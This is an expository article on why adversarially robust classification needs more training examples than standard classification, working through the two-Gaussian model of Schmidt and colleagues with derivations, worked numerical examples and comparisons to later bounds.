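# How many examples robust classification needs: lower bounds from the two-Gaussian model

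## The two-Gaussian model and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Machine learning builds classifiers from correctly labeled training examples. These classifiers are often very accurate on new inputs of the same kind, but an attacker can make many of them fail with a small, well-chosen change to the input, sometimes one that a person cannot see. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. A classifier is robust if it gives the right label under every change up to a stated size.

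In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (April 2018; NeurIPS 2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed that, for data from two Gaussian clouds, a robust classifier can need about √d times as many labelled examples as an accurate one, where d is the number of coordinates in an input. No learning method can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor. Most early work on robustness looked for better attacks and defences, and assumed that a training set sufficient for accuracy would also be sufficient for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues questioned this assumption after seeing a neural network withstand attacks on its training photographs, from the CIFAR-10 collection, but not on new ones.

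### The model

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its label y is +1 or −1. The model has two parameters, a vector θ with d coordinates and a noise level σ.

1. A fair coin decides whether y is +1 or −1.
2. The input x comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean yθ and covariance σ²I. In other words, x is yθ plus separate bell-shaped noise in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ.

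Examples with label +1 therefore form a round cloud centred on θ, and examples with label −1 form an identical cloud centred on −θ. The clouds overlap more as σ increases. The learner does not know θ and has to produce a classifier from n labelled examples.

Most of what follows uses a two-coordinate example with θ = (1, 1) and σ = 1. If the coin gives y = +1 and the noise is (−0.3, −0.9), the input is x = (0.7, 0.1). If the coin gives y = −1 and the noise is (0.4, −0.2), the input is x = (−0.6, −1.2).

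Statisticians have studied this set-up for decades under the name of discriminant analysis. When θ is known, the most accurate classifier is the sign of θ·x, the sum of the products θᵢxᵢ, as Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) note in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. The adversary was new in 2018. Schmidt and colleagues justified using such a simple model by explaining that they wanted a lower bound. If a simple problem already needs many examples, they argued, any richer problem that can reproduce it needs at least as many. That argument applies to images only to the extent that they do reproduce the model, which is an empirical question. The model is still in use. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) applies a version with general covariance to simplified transformers,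 the type of network behind language models, and proves that they too need more labelled demonstrations for robust prediction than for standard prediction.

### Standard error, robust error and sample complexity

The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a fresh, unchanged input x with label y. In the two-coordinate case, one possible rule is to answer with the sign of x₁ + x₂. On the input (0.7, 0.1), the sum is 0.8, so the rule correctly answers +1. Its standard error is 7.9%, the lowest possible for any rule.

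The robust error involves an adversary who sees the input x, its label and the classifier, and may replace x with any x′ within a budget ε. It is the probability that at least one such x′ is misclassified. Schmidt and colleagues measure the budget in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, so all coordinates may change by up to ε at once. With two coordinates, the allowed inputs fill a square of side 2ε centered on x, and with three they fill a cube.

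Let ε be 0.5. The adversary can change (0.7, 0.1) to (0.2, −0.4), whose coordinates sum to −0.2, so the rule outputs −1. This input adds nothing to the standard error but counts towards the robust error. If ε were 0.3, the adversary could lower the sum only to 0.2, and the rule would still classify the input correctly.

The adversary can always leave x unchanged, so the robust error is never smaller than the standard error. Both errors are 1/2 for a classifier that always answers +1, since no change to x affects its answer. Achieving a robust error of 1/2 therefore requires no data.

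The training examples are clean, and the adversary acts only on new inputs after training. Tampering with training data is a separate problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls it poisoning and calls attacks at test time evasion.

Sample complexity is the number of labelled training examples needed to bring an error below a stated level. It can be defined for a particular learning method or, by taking the best possible method, for the problem itself. The sample-mean classifier, a simple method, averages y times x over the training examples to get w, then predicts the sign of w·x. In the two-coordinate case, its standard error, averaged over random training sets, is 18.4% after one example, 12.9% after two, 10.8% after three and 9.8% after four. Its sample complexity for a target of 10%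 is therefore four.

A target of 5% would be impossible to meet with any amount of data, because even the best rule errs 7.9% of the time. The lowest possible robust error here is 24.0% at ε = 0.5. Comparing the two sample complexities is informative only when some classifier meets both targets.

### The robust error of a linear rule

The sample-mean classifier is linear, meaning that it predicts the sign of w·x for some weight vector w. Both kinds of error have exact formulas for linear classifiers, and most of the later argument depends on these formulas.

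Call y(w·x) the score of an example. The rule is right when the score is positive and wrong when it is negative. Since x is yθ plus noise, and y times y is 1, the score equals w·θ plus a noise term. That term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t; for example Q(0) = 1/2, Q(1) is about 16% and Q(2) about 2%. The score falls below zero with probability

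standard error = Q( w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Now the adversary adds a change δ to x, which changes the score by y(w·δ). Moving coordinate i by at most ε can lower the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and the adversary achieves this by setting δᵢ to −ε times the sign of ywᵢ. The L-infinity constraint limits each coordinate separately, so the adversary can make all these moves together. The total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁.

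The sum ‖w‖₁ is an example of a dual norm. Given a norm for measuring changes, the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of norm at most 1. For any norm, the worst change within a budget ε lowers the score by ε times the dual norm of w. If the budget limits the L2 norm of the change (its ordinary length), the dual norm is also the L2 norm, ‖w‖₂.

The loss ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every input, so the example survives the attack exactly when its original score was above ε‖w‖₁. The threshold moves up from zero to that value, and the Gaussian calculation is otherwise unchanged:

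robust error = Q( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula in this form. Schmidt and colleagues use the same dual-norm step but replace Q with a simpler exponential upper bound, which is enough for their purpose.

The table puts numbers on three rules for θ = (1, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Weights w | w·θ | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | Standard error | Robust error |
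|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 3.16 | 26.4% | 50.0% |

For the weights (1, 1) the robust calculation is (2 − 0.5 × 2)/1.41 = 0.71, and Q(0.71) is 24.0%. In the weights (3, −1), the second weight has the wrong sign, as a learner with few and noisy examples might easily get it. That weight takes 1 away from w·θ and also adds 1 to ‖w‖₁, which the adversary can exploit. The rule still labels nearly three in four unchanged inputs correctly, but against the adversary it does no better than a constant answer.

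With many coordinates, the attack term can become very large. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), lecture notes from a course by Julia Kempe, gives the early intuition that if all d weights are of order 1, changing each coordinate by ε can shift the score by order εd. In the formula, the size of the attack term depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 when a single coordinate carries all the weight and √d when the weight is spread evenly. An evenly spread rule therefore needs w·θ/‖w‖₂ to exceed ε√d before it beats a constant answer under attack, whereas a few multiples of σ are enough for accuracy on unchanged inputs.

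Under an L2 budget, the linear rule with the lower standard error also has the lower robust error, because the attack subtracts the same ε/σ inside Q for every linear rule. This may not be true under an L-infinity budget, because rules at the same angle to θ can differ in ‖w‖₁.

### The scale of the model

Schmidt and colleagues work with vectors θ whose length is √d, or close to it, so a typical coordinate of the class mean has size about 1. This choice loses no generality, because multiplying θ, σ and ε by the same positive number leaves both error formulas unchanged.

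Under the convention, ε is measured in units of the typical signal, so ε = 0.5 means that the adversary may move each coordinate by half of the typical signal in it. The 8/255 used in many CIFAR-10 experiments is on a different scale, as a fraction of the range of pixel values. The size of the signal can also vary across coordinates. For their lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw every coordinate of θ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, which makes about 38% of the coordinates smaller than 0.5 in absolute value. In those coordinates, a perturbation of 0.5 is enough to reverse the signal.

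Consider d = 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of +1 or −1, and noise σ = 10. Schmidt and colleagues compare the two sample complexities at noise of this order, d^(1/4). The sign of a single coordinate gives the wrong label 46% of the time, but the rule with w = θ, which combines all the coordinates, has a standard error of Q(10), effectively zero. At ε = 0.5 its robust error is Q(5), about three in ten million. So an excellent robust classifier exists, and the difficulty is learning it from noisy examples.

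A large enough adversarial budget can rule out robust classification altogether, and how large it must be depends on how the mean is spread across coordinates. Dan and colleagues show this by comparing two means of equal length. With d = 36, σ = 1 and ε = 1, one mean could be 1 in all 36 coordinates and the other 6 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Both have length 6, so the best standard error is about one in a billion for each. For the evenly spread mean, the adversary can shift both classes so that they are centered at the origin, and no classifier gets its robust error below 1/2. For the concentrated mean, the adversary can only shorten the signal from 6 to 5, and the best robust error is about three in ten million.

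A different line of work studies problems of the first sort, where no robust classifier exists at any sample size. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) derives limits from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, without reference to training data. Schmidt and colleagues state their guarantee for the sample-mean classifier only for budgets up to ε = 1/4, where some signal remains after the attack and more examples can help.

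## Why one example can give accuracy and averaging gives robustness

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, at a suitable noise level, the sample-mean classifier reaches 1% standard error with one training example and 1% robust error with on the order of ε²√d examples. Both proofs depend on how closely the learned weights w align with the true mean θ.

### Learning from one example

With one training example (x, y), the sample-mean classifier uses w = yx. Since x is yθ plus noise, multiplying by y gives both classes the same distribution, centered at θ. So w = θ + g, where g is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

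In the formula for the standard error, Q(w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂)), w·θ equals θ·θ + g·θ. Since θ has length √d, θ·θ is d, and g·θ has mean zero and standard deviation σ√d, which is small next to d when σ is well below √d. Cagnetta and colleagues simplify this by rotating the axes until θ points along the first one, so that only one of the d noise values affects w·θ.

The length of w, by contrast, picks up noise from every coordinate. Each coordinate adds σ² on average to the squared length, so ‖w‖₂ is about √d·√(1 + σ²). Together these give

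standard error after one example ≈ Q( √d / (σ√(1 + σ²)) ).

For σ well above 1, the value inside Q is close to √d/σ², so the error is small as long as σ is below d^(1/4) by a constant factor. The error is about Q(1), or 16%, at σ = d^(1/4), and about 1% at σ = 0.66 d^(1/4).

With d = 10,000 again, every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1, and σ = 5 (half of d^(1/4)), one example gives w·θ ≈ 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ ≈ 510. The standard classification error is therefore about Q(3.9), or roughly one in 20,000. Yet w is a poor estimate of θ. The angle between them is about 79 degrees, and 42% of the weights have the wrong sign.

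The rule is accurate anyway because the effects of the errors in w mostly cancel. On a fresh input, these errors multiply the noise in the input, which gives 10,000 random terms with a typical size of σ² = 25. Their signs are random, so their sum is typically only about 25 × √10,000 = 2,500, compared with about 250,000 if they all had the same sign. The signal terms all have the same sign and add up to 10,000, four times the typical noise sum.

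### The guarantee for standard error

Schmidt and colleagues turn this calculation into their Theorem 4. If θ has length √d and σ is at most c·d^(1/4), for a universal constant c, then with high probability over the draw of the single training example, the classifier learned from it has a standard error of at most 1% on fresh inputs.

1. The length ‖w‖₂ is below (1 + 2σ)√d, except with probability at most e^(−d/2).
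2. The product w·θ is above d/2, except with probability at most e^(−d/(8σ²)).
3. When both hold, w·θ/‖w‖₂ is at least √d/(2 + 4σ), and an exponential bound on Q shows that the standard error is at most exp(−d / (2σ²(2 + 4σ)²)).
4. This is at most β whenever σ ≤ d^(1/4) / (5√log(1/β)), where log is the natural logarithm.

The condition in step 4 is the paper's Corollary 19. For β = 1%, it requires σ to be below about 0.09·d^(1/4), which is about seven times stricter than the direct calculation above. The proof uses only half of w·θ and a loose bound on the length of w. These choices lower the constant but don't change the power d^(1/4).

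Schmidt and colleagues chose this noise level so that one example would be enough, which keeps the bounds simple. They note that a more general version could start from more than one example. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves the one-example result for a more general family of Gaussian models, with the same 1% error and noise of order d^(1/4).

### Why the same weights fail under attack

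An L-infinity adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the score, so the size of every weight matters. Rotating the axes no longer simplifies the problem, because a rotation tilts the cube of allowed changes.

In the example with σ = 5, the true mean has ‖θ‖₁ = 10,000, but the learned weights have ‖w‖₁ ≈ 40,700, because a typical weight is mostly noise, and noise doesn't cancel when absolute values are summed. With a budget of ε = 0.25, the adversary can lower the score by about 10,200, slightly more than the average score of 10,000. The robust error is then about 53%, worse than always giving the same answer. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can lower the score by about 20,300 and make the classifier get nearly every input wrong.

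Random noise in a new input is unrelated to the errors in w, so the products of the two largely cancel when summed. The adversary instead chooses each coordinate's change according to the sign of its weight. A weight that is wrong by 5 then reduces the margin by about 5ε, and 10,000 such reductions add up without cancelling. The total grows like d under attack, compared with √d under random noise.

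For large σ, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd, because the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The attack outweighs the signal d once ε exceeds about 1.25/σ. At noise of order d^(1/4), one example therefore protects only against budgets of order d^(−1/4), which shrink towards zero as d grows.

### What averaging changes

With n examples, w is the average of n copies of θ, each with independent noise added. The signal stays the same, and the noise in each weight falls from σ to σ/√n. The product w·θ is still about d, while the length of w falls to about √d·√(1 + σ²/n).

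The loss from the attack has two parts. The adversary can push against θ itself, which costs at most ε‖θ‖₁. This is no larger than εd, because a vector of length √d has absolute values that sum to at most d. The adversary can also push against the remaining noise in w, which costs about 0.8εσd/√n. The total loss is thus at most about

εd + 0.8εσd/√n.

More data reduces only the term that contains √n. Cagnetta and colleagues also identify the product of noise and perturbation as the term that averaging must reduce. They give the size of the perturbation's inner product with θ as ε√d, which is correct for a perturbation with random signs, but an adversary who matches the signs of θ can reach εd.

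The average score, d, exceeds the total loss when √n is greater than 0.8εσ/(1 − ε). For budgets up to 1/4, the factor 1 − ε is at least 3/4, so n of order ε²σ² is enough for a typical input to stay correctly classified under attack. The sample-mean classifier also needs n of this order. Adding a fixed mean to Gaussian noise cannot lower its average absolute value, so ‖w‖₁ is at least about 0.8σd/√n for every θ. If n is below 0.64ε²σ², the attack lowers the score by more than its average, and the robust error is above 1/2. This limit does not rule out that another method could learn more from the same examples.

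For the robust error to be low, the margin must also exceed the noise from the fresh input, which has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ in the score. When n is of order ε²σ², this standard deviation is roughly σ√d/ε, which is small compared with d if ε is well above σ/√d. If σ is of order d^(1/4), the number of examples is of order ε²√d, and ε must be well above d^(−1/4).

The table shows the example with σ = 5 as n grows, using typical values for the random quantities. The product w·θ is about 10,000 in every row.

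| Examples n | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,700 | 510 | below 0.01% | 53% | above 99.9% |
| 3 | 24,400 | 306 | below 0.01% | 0.5% | 93% |
| 5 | 19,600 | 245 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 43% |
| 10 | 15,100 | 187 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.4% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from ε = 0.25 to ε = 0.5 multiplies ε²σ² by four and raises the number of examples needed for a robust error of 1% from three to ten. A standard error of 1% needs only one example.

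The learner in this table does not need to know ε. Carmon and colleagues point out that standard and robust accuracy align in this model. Any linear rule with w·θ/‖w‖₂ above ε√d classifies a typical input correctly under attack. After dividing by the length of θ, the condition is that the cosine of the angle between w and θ exceeds ε. For standard accuracy, a cosine of a few times σ/√d is enough. In the worked example, σ/√d is 0.05, and one training example gives a cosine of 0.196.

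The condition works for every linear rule because ‖w‖₁ is at most √d·‖w‖₂. Kumano finds a gap of the same order for transformers under an L2 budget of size ε√d, where the attack lowers the margin by exactly ε√d·‖w‖₂. To get within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, transformers need one demonstration for standard prediction and on the order of √d for robust prediction.

### The guarantee for robust error

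Theorem 5 of Schmidt and colleagues makes the argument about averaging precise. In the version with explicit constants, their Corollary 22, θ has length √d and σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))) over the training examples, the sample-mean classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if

- n ≥ 1, for budgets ε up to d^(−1/4)/4;
- n ≥ 64ε²√d, for budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

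The proof reuses the bounds on w·θ and ‖w‖₂ for n examples, which give w·θ/‖w‖₂ ≥ √d·(2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ). Subtracting the largest possible loss, ε√d, and requiring a robust error of at most β leads to the condition

ε ≤ (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ) − σ√(2 log(1/β))/√d.

The fraction rises towards 1 as n grows, because w turns towards θ. The subtracted term is the margin for noise in fresh inputs.

Substituting n = 64ε²√d gives √n = 8εd^(1/4). Since ε is at least d^(−1/4)/4, the numerator is at least 12εd^(1/4). Since ε is at most 1/4 and σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, the denominator is at most 4d^(1/4) + d^(1/4)/8, so the fraction is at least 2.4ε. For β = 1%, subtracting the margin of at most ε/2 leaves at least 1.9ε, which exceeds the required ε. For the small budgets, the same condition with n = 1 allows every ε up to d^(−1/4)/4.

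For d = 10,000, the corollary covers noise up to σ = 10/32 ≈ 0.31, and its two cases meet at ε = 0.025. One example is enough at ε = 0.02, while at ε = 0.25 the corollary gives a sample size of 64 × 0.0625 × 100 = 400.

Those 400 examples are far more than necessary. Putting n = 1 and σ = 0.3125 directly into the condition above shows that a single example is enough for budgets up to about 0.298. At such low noise, fewer than one weight in a thousand has the wrong sign when the coordinates of θ are ±1. The jump from one required example to four at the switch is also an artifact of the proof.

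The constants are loose because the corollary combines a small noise level with a large multiplier. At the highest noise it allows, √d equals 1,024σ², so 64ε²√d is about 65,000 times ε²σ². For a mean with coordinates ±1 and a budget of 1/4, one example stops being enough for robustness at this noise level only when d reaches roughly 600 million. Theorem 5 gives the right growth with ε and d, but its constants are a poor guide to how many examples a problem of moderate size needs.

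Carmon and colleagues obtain much better constants at the higher noise level σ = d^(1/4). They bound the ratio ‖w‖₂²/(w·θ)² directly, and the result is close to

w·θ/(σ‖w‖₂) ≈ 1/√(1/n + 1/√d).

This grows like √n until n approaches √d, then levels off near d^(1/4), the value for w = θ. The attack subtracts at most εd^(1/4), so √n has to exceed εd^(1/4). Provably, 4ε²√d examples bring the expected robust error to 0.1% or less, once ε²√d exceeds a constant. The last inequality in the proof holds only if that constant is at least about 56, so ε = 1/4 requires roughly 800,000 coordinates.

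### How the gap depends on the noise level

Carmon and colleagues also give a version that starts from more than one example, setting σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) so that n₀ examples guarantee a standard error of at most 1/3. The sample-mean classifier then reaches the robust target with 4ε²√(n₀d) examples, which is 4ε²√(d/n₀) times n₀. Raising n₀ from 1 to 16 doubles the noise and reduces the ratio between the two sample sizes to a quarter of its previous value.

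Lower noise also narrows the gap between the sample sizes needed for accuracy and robustness. One example still gives accuracy, but robustness needs a number of order ε²σ², which falls as σ falls. Once εσ is below about 1, a single example gives both. For a fixed ε, the gap is therefore widest at noise of order d^(1/4), the level that Schmidt and colleagues chose.

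## Why no learning method can use far fewer examples

The sample-mean classifier needs on the order of ε²σ² examples to withstand an attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, because a small training set contains too little information about θ for any classifier to do better under attack than always giving the same answer. Cagnetta and colleagues, by contrast, derive the √d requirement only for the sample-mean rule.

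### The lower bound

Here a learning method is any function that takes n labelled examples and returns a classifier. θ is drawn from N(0, I), so each coordinate is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method can use this distribution and the noise level, but its only information about the particular θ comes from the examples.

Theorem 6 concerns noise of order d^(1/4). If n is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d, every method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. The expectation averages over θ, the training set and the fresh input. Corollary 23 gives the same conclusion for every noise level σ, with an explicit constant, under the condition

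n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d).

When σ² = √d, the right-hand side is ε²√d/(8 log d). Carmon and colleagues guarantee robustness at that noise level with 4ε²√d examples, which is 32 log d times that number.

Both results follow from Theorem 11, which holds for all values of n, d, σ and ε:

expected robust error ≥ ½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε ).

Here v is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables, and ‖v‖∞ is the largest of their absolute values.

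As before, someone who knows θ can classify robustly at noise of order d^(1/4) and ε = 0.5, so the bound reflects how hard θ is to learn.

### The proof

For each training example (x, y), let z = yx, which is Gaussian with mean θ for both classes. The expected robust error is an average over θ, then over the training sets that θ can produce, and then over fresh examples. Schmidt and colleagues reverse the first two averages, which does not change the result. They fix the training set and average over the values of θ that could have produced it, weighting each by its probability given the data. The classifier stays the same as θ varies, because it depends on θ only through the training set.

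**The posterior.** Statisticians call the distribution of θ given the data the posterior. In this model it is Gaussian, with mean

m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄,

where z̄ is the average of the vectors z. Its variance in every coordinate is σ²/(σ² + n). The factor n/(σ² + n) pulls the average towards zero, and does so strongly when the examples are few and noisy. In two dimensions with σ = 1, suppose that the only training example gives z = (0.7, 0.1). Then m = (0.35, 0.05), and each coordinate of θ has a posterior variance of 1/2.

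A new input with label +1 is θ plus new noise. Given the training set, θ is still uncertain, so the input is Gaussian around m, with variance σ² + σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate, or 1.5 in the example. An input with label −1 is Gaussian around −m with the same variance, so the two classes differ only in the sign of their centre.

If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every input with label +1 and add m to every input with label −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at the origin, so an altered input carries no information about its label. Let p be the probability that the classifier outputs +1 on an input from this distribution. The classifier errs with probability 1 − p on inputs with label +1 and p on inputs with label −1, so its average error is 1/2. An adversary who also adapts to the classifier can cause at least this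 much error.

In the two-coordinate example, a budget of 0.5 is enough to remove (0.35, 0.05) completely. The sample-mean classifier, with w = (0.7, 0.1), has an average robust error of 57% over the posterior. Its robust error is 29% if θ is (1, 1), but other plausible values of θ raise the average.

The last step is to find the probability that m fits within the budget. Over all θ and training sets, each coordinate of z̄ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + σ²/n, where the 1 comes from θ and σ²/n from the noise. Since m is z̄ multiplied by n/(σ² + n), each coordinate of m has variance n/(σ² + n). So m has the same distribution as √(n/(σ² + n)) · v, and the probability that it fits within the budget is exactly the one in Theorem 11.

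A standard Gaussian variable exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most e^(−t²/2), so the largest of d such variables exceeds t with probability at most d·e^(−t²/2). Schmidt and colleagues take t = 2√(2 log d), which makes this bound less than 1/d. When n satisfies the condition in Corollary 23, √(n/(σ² + n)) is at most ε/t, so m fits within the budget with probability at least 1 − 1/d. Taking t = 2√(log d) would also be enough and would double the permitted n to ε²σ²/(4 log d).

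For d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the corollary requires n ≤ 0.34, so it does not cover even one example, while Theorem 11 gives a lower bound of 49.7% for one example. The table shows a larger case, with d = 100 million, σ = 100 and ε = 0.5, where the corollary covers up to 16 examples.

| Examples n | Typical size of a coordinate of m | Average number of coordinates of m above ε | Lower bound on robust error |
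|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.040 | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | 0.077 | 0.01 | 49.5% |
| 75 | 0.086 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 50 | 0% |

The bound falls so abruptly because the proof leaves out all errors in cases where even one coordinate of m exceeds the budget. At n = 100, only about 50 of the 100 million coordinates exceed it, and the adversary can still cancel all the others. The sample-mean classifier needs about 1,900 examples here before its robust error falls below 1/2. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) derives the exact lowest error at each sample size, which can be used to examine the factor of log d between the upper and lower bounds.

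### What the bound assumes

The lower bound on the average robust error over θ implies a worst-case bound, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. For every method, the robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 for at least one mean θ. Dan and colleagues later stated a lower bound in this worst-case form. The average also limits the share of means for which a method can have a low robust error. If a method has a robust error of 1% for a share p of all means, its average error is at most 0.01p + (1 − p), which is compatible with the bound only if p is at most about 51%.

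A more important reason the Gaussian distribution of θ matters is that it gives the learner almost no information about θ before the first example. Suppose instead that θ is either a known vector a or −a, where a is a typical draw from N(0, I), with d = 10,000 and σ = 10 as before. One training example then identifies θ almost with certainty, so the learner can use w = θ and get a robust error of about one in a billion at ε = 0.5.

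Schmidt and colleagues raise this possibility for images. They suggest that building in more knowledge of images than convolutional and pooling layers already provide could help a network learn robustly. They also point out that noise in real images may be much smaller than in the model.

The bound holds however much computing power is available, because the missing information is not in the training set. Simple averaging already comes close to the bound, so computing time is not the obstacle in this model. For richer classifiers, computing time is a separate problem. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) studies Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels and compares its algorithm with classifiers for which at most a share Kr of inputs lie within distance r of the decision boundary. To come within α of the best of them, the algorithm takes time d^(K²/α⁴), up to logarithmic factors in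 the exponent. The known running time without robustness has α² in place of α⁴.

The proof also assumes nothing about the form of the classifier except that it always answers +1 or −1, so the same bound applies to linear rules, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks. Random choices during training do not help, since the bound holds for each possible outcome of those choices. The theorem would not cover a classifier that could answer "don't know" without that counting as an error. This generality is specific to the Gaussian model. For a second model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for linear classifiers only.

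The lower bound on robust error cannot be raised above 1/2, because a constant classifier attains that error. A referee objected, in the reports NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, that the upper and lower bounds refer to different error levels, 1% and nearly 1/2. The comparison still holds, because a method with an expected robust error near 1/2 has not reached 1%. Both sample complexities can therefore use a target of 1%. One example is then enough to reach the target for standard error, while reaching it for robust error requires more examples than the number in Theorem 6.

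An attack can push the error of particular classifiers well above 1/2. With one example and ε = 0.5, the sample-mean classifier in the earlier case with σ = 5 got nearly every input wrong. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether every classifier with high standard accuracy must fail on almost all inputs when examples are scarce.

The referees also questioned how special the model is. One noted that a single example can be enough for accuracy only because the two classes are symmetric, so an example of one class also locates the other. The proof of the lower bound uses the same symmetry to move both classes to the origin with one vector. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* partly answers the concern by proving a corresponding lower bound for a wider family of Gaussian models, in which the learner estimates an offset as well as the weights.

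### One perturbation for every method

The vector m depends only on the training examples, not on the learning method. An adversary who has the training set can compute m once, then subtract it from or add it to each new input, depending on the label. If m fits within the budget, every classifier that a method could produce from those examples then has an average error of 1/2.

Schmidt and colleagues connect this result to transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. In the Gaussian model, an attack transfers because all methods rely on the same information about θ, and the adversary removes that information from the inputs. The proof covers only methods that learn from the same training set. Its result is an average over the plausible values of θ, so two classifiers may fail on different inputs, and one may do well for a particular θ.

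The same argument applies when the test data come from a slightly different distribution, in which an adversary may move the class means by up to ε in each coordinate but may not alter individual inputs afterwards. Moving the means from θ and −θ to θ − m and −θ + m has the same effect as changing every input by m. The lower bound therefore holds for this weaker adversary too, and the errors occur on unaltered inputs from the shifted distribution.

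The shift can be very small. With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and one training example, a typical coordinate of m is about 0.1 and the largest is about 0.4. The shift only reduces the length of the mean from about 100 to 99.5, so someone who knew the new mean could still classify almost without error. Before the shift, the sample-mean classifier misclassifies about 16% of examples. After it, every method has an error of about 1/2 on average, because the shift has removed the small part of θ that the training example revealed.

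Dan and colleagues prove that any classifier's robust error under mean θ is at least its standard error under any mean θ′ within the adversary's budget of θ, because the adversary can add y(θ′ − θ) to each input. A lower bound on standard error under shifted means is therefore also a lower bound on robust error. Robust error may be higher, because the adversary can choose each change based on the classifier and the input.

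### Why margin bounds miss the gap

The referee who pointed out the symmetry of the classes also asked how these results relate to max-margin classifiers. Such a classifier separates the training classes with the flat boundary farthest from the nearest example, and that distance is the margin. A larger margin lets the training examples be perturbed further without crossing the boundary, so margin theory might seem a natural way to estimate how many examples robustness requires.

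The usual bound applies to inputs of length at most ρ with margin γ. It gives a standard error of order

√( (ρ/γ)² / n ),

without direct dependence on d. In the two-Gaussian model with noise of order d^(1/4), a typical input has length of order d^(3/4). Half of the examples lie within √d of the boundary for w = θ, so γ is at most of order √d. The ratio (ρ/γ)² is then at least of order √d, and the bound calls for at least that many examples for standard accuracy. (Schmidt and colleagues print d^(1/4) here, but the formula gives √d.)

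One example is enough for accuracy, but the margin bound overestimates the number needed by a factor of order √d. Robustness at a fixed perturbation budget also requires on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Comparing the margin bound with the robust sample complexity would therefore show no clear gap.

For d = 10,000 and σ = 5, a typical input has length 510 and lies about 100 from the boundary, so (ρ/γ)² is about 26. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 260,000 examples for an error of 1%, but the sample-mean classifier has an error of about 0.005% after a single example.

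The margin bound is so pessimistic because it uses only two lengths, ρ and γ. It therefore has to hold for every distribution that shares them, including those in which errors in the weights affect many inputs in the same way. In the two-Gaussian model, however, the noise spreads over all d directions and mostly cancels. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2012) shows that margin theory can take more of the distribution into account, and gives a tight characterization of the sample complexity of large-margin classification with L2 regularization.

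Margin bounds can show a gap between standard and robust error for data outside the two-Gaussian model. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that some linear rule separates with zero robust error, with the ratio of the data's diameter to its margin kept below a constant. The max-margin classifier then has an expected standard error of order 1/n. But for every learning method and every n, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least order d/n.

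In the hard cases, the gap between the classes is just wide enough for one boundary to withstand every perturbation within the adversary's budget. Many other boundaries are accurate but not robust, and the learner can locate the robust one only from examples near the edges of the classes. The number of these examples it needs grows with d. The lowest achievable standard and robust errors are both zero in these cases, whereas in the two-Gaussian model they are positive and different.

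When the classes stay separated by a margin even after perturbation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain a robust error of order 1/n with a simple algorithm that attacks each training example and corrects the weights if the attack succeeds. Their bound replaces the usual ratio of diameter to margin with the same ratio measured after expanding each point to include all its allowed perturbations. The bound has no explicit dependence on the dimension d, but an L-infinity budget of ε expands each point into a cube with a diagonal of 2ε√d, so the dimension can still affect the bound through the diameter.

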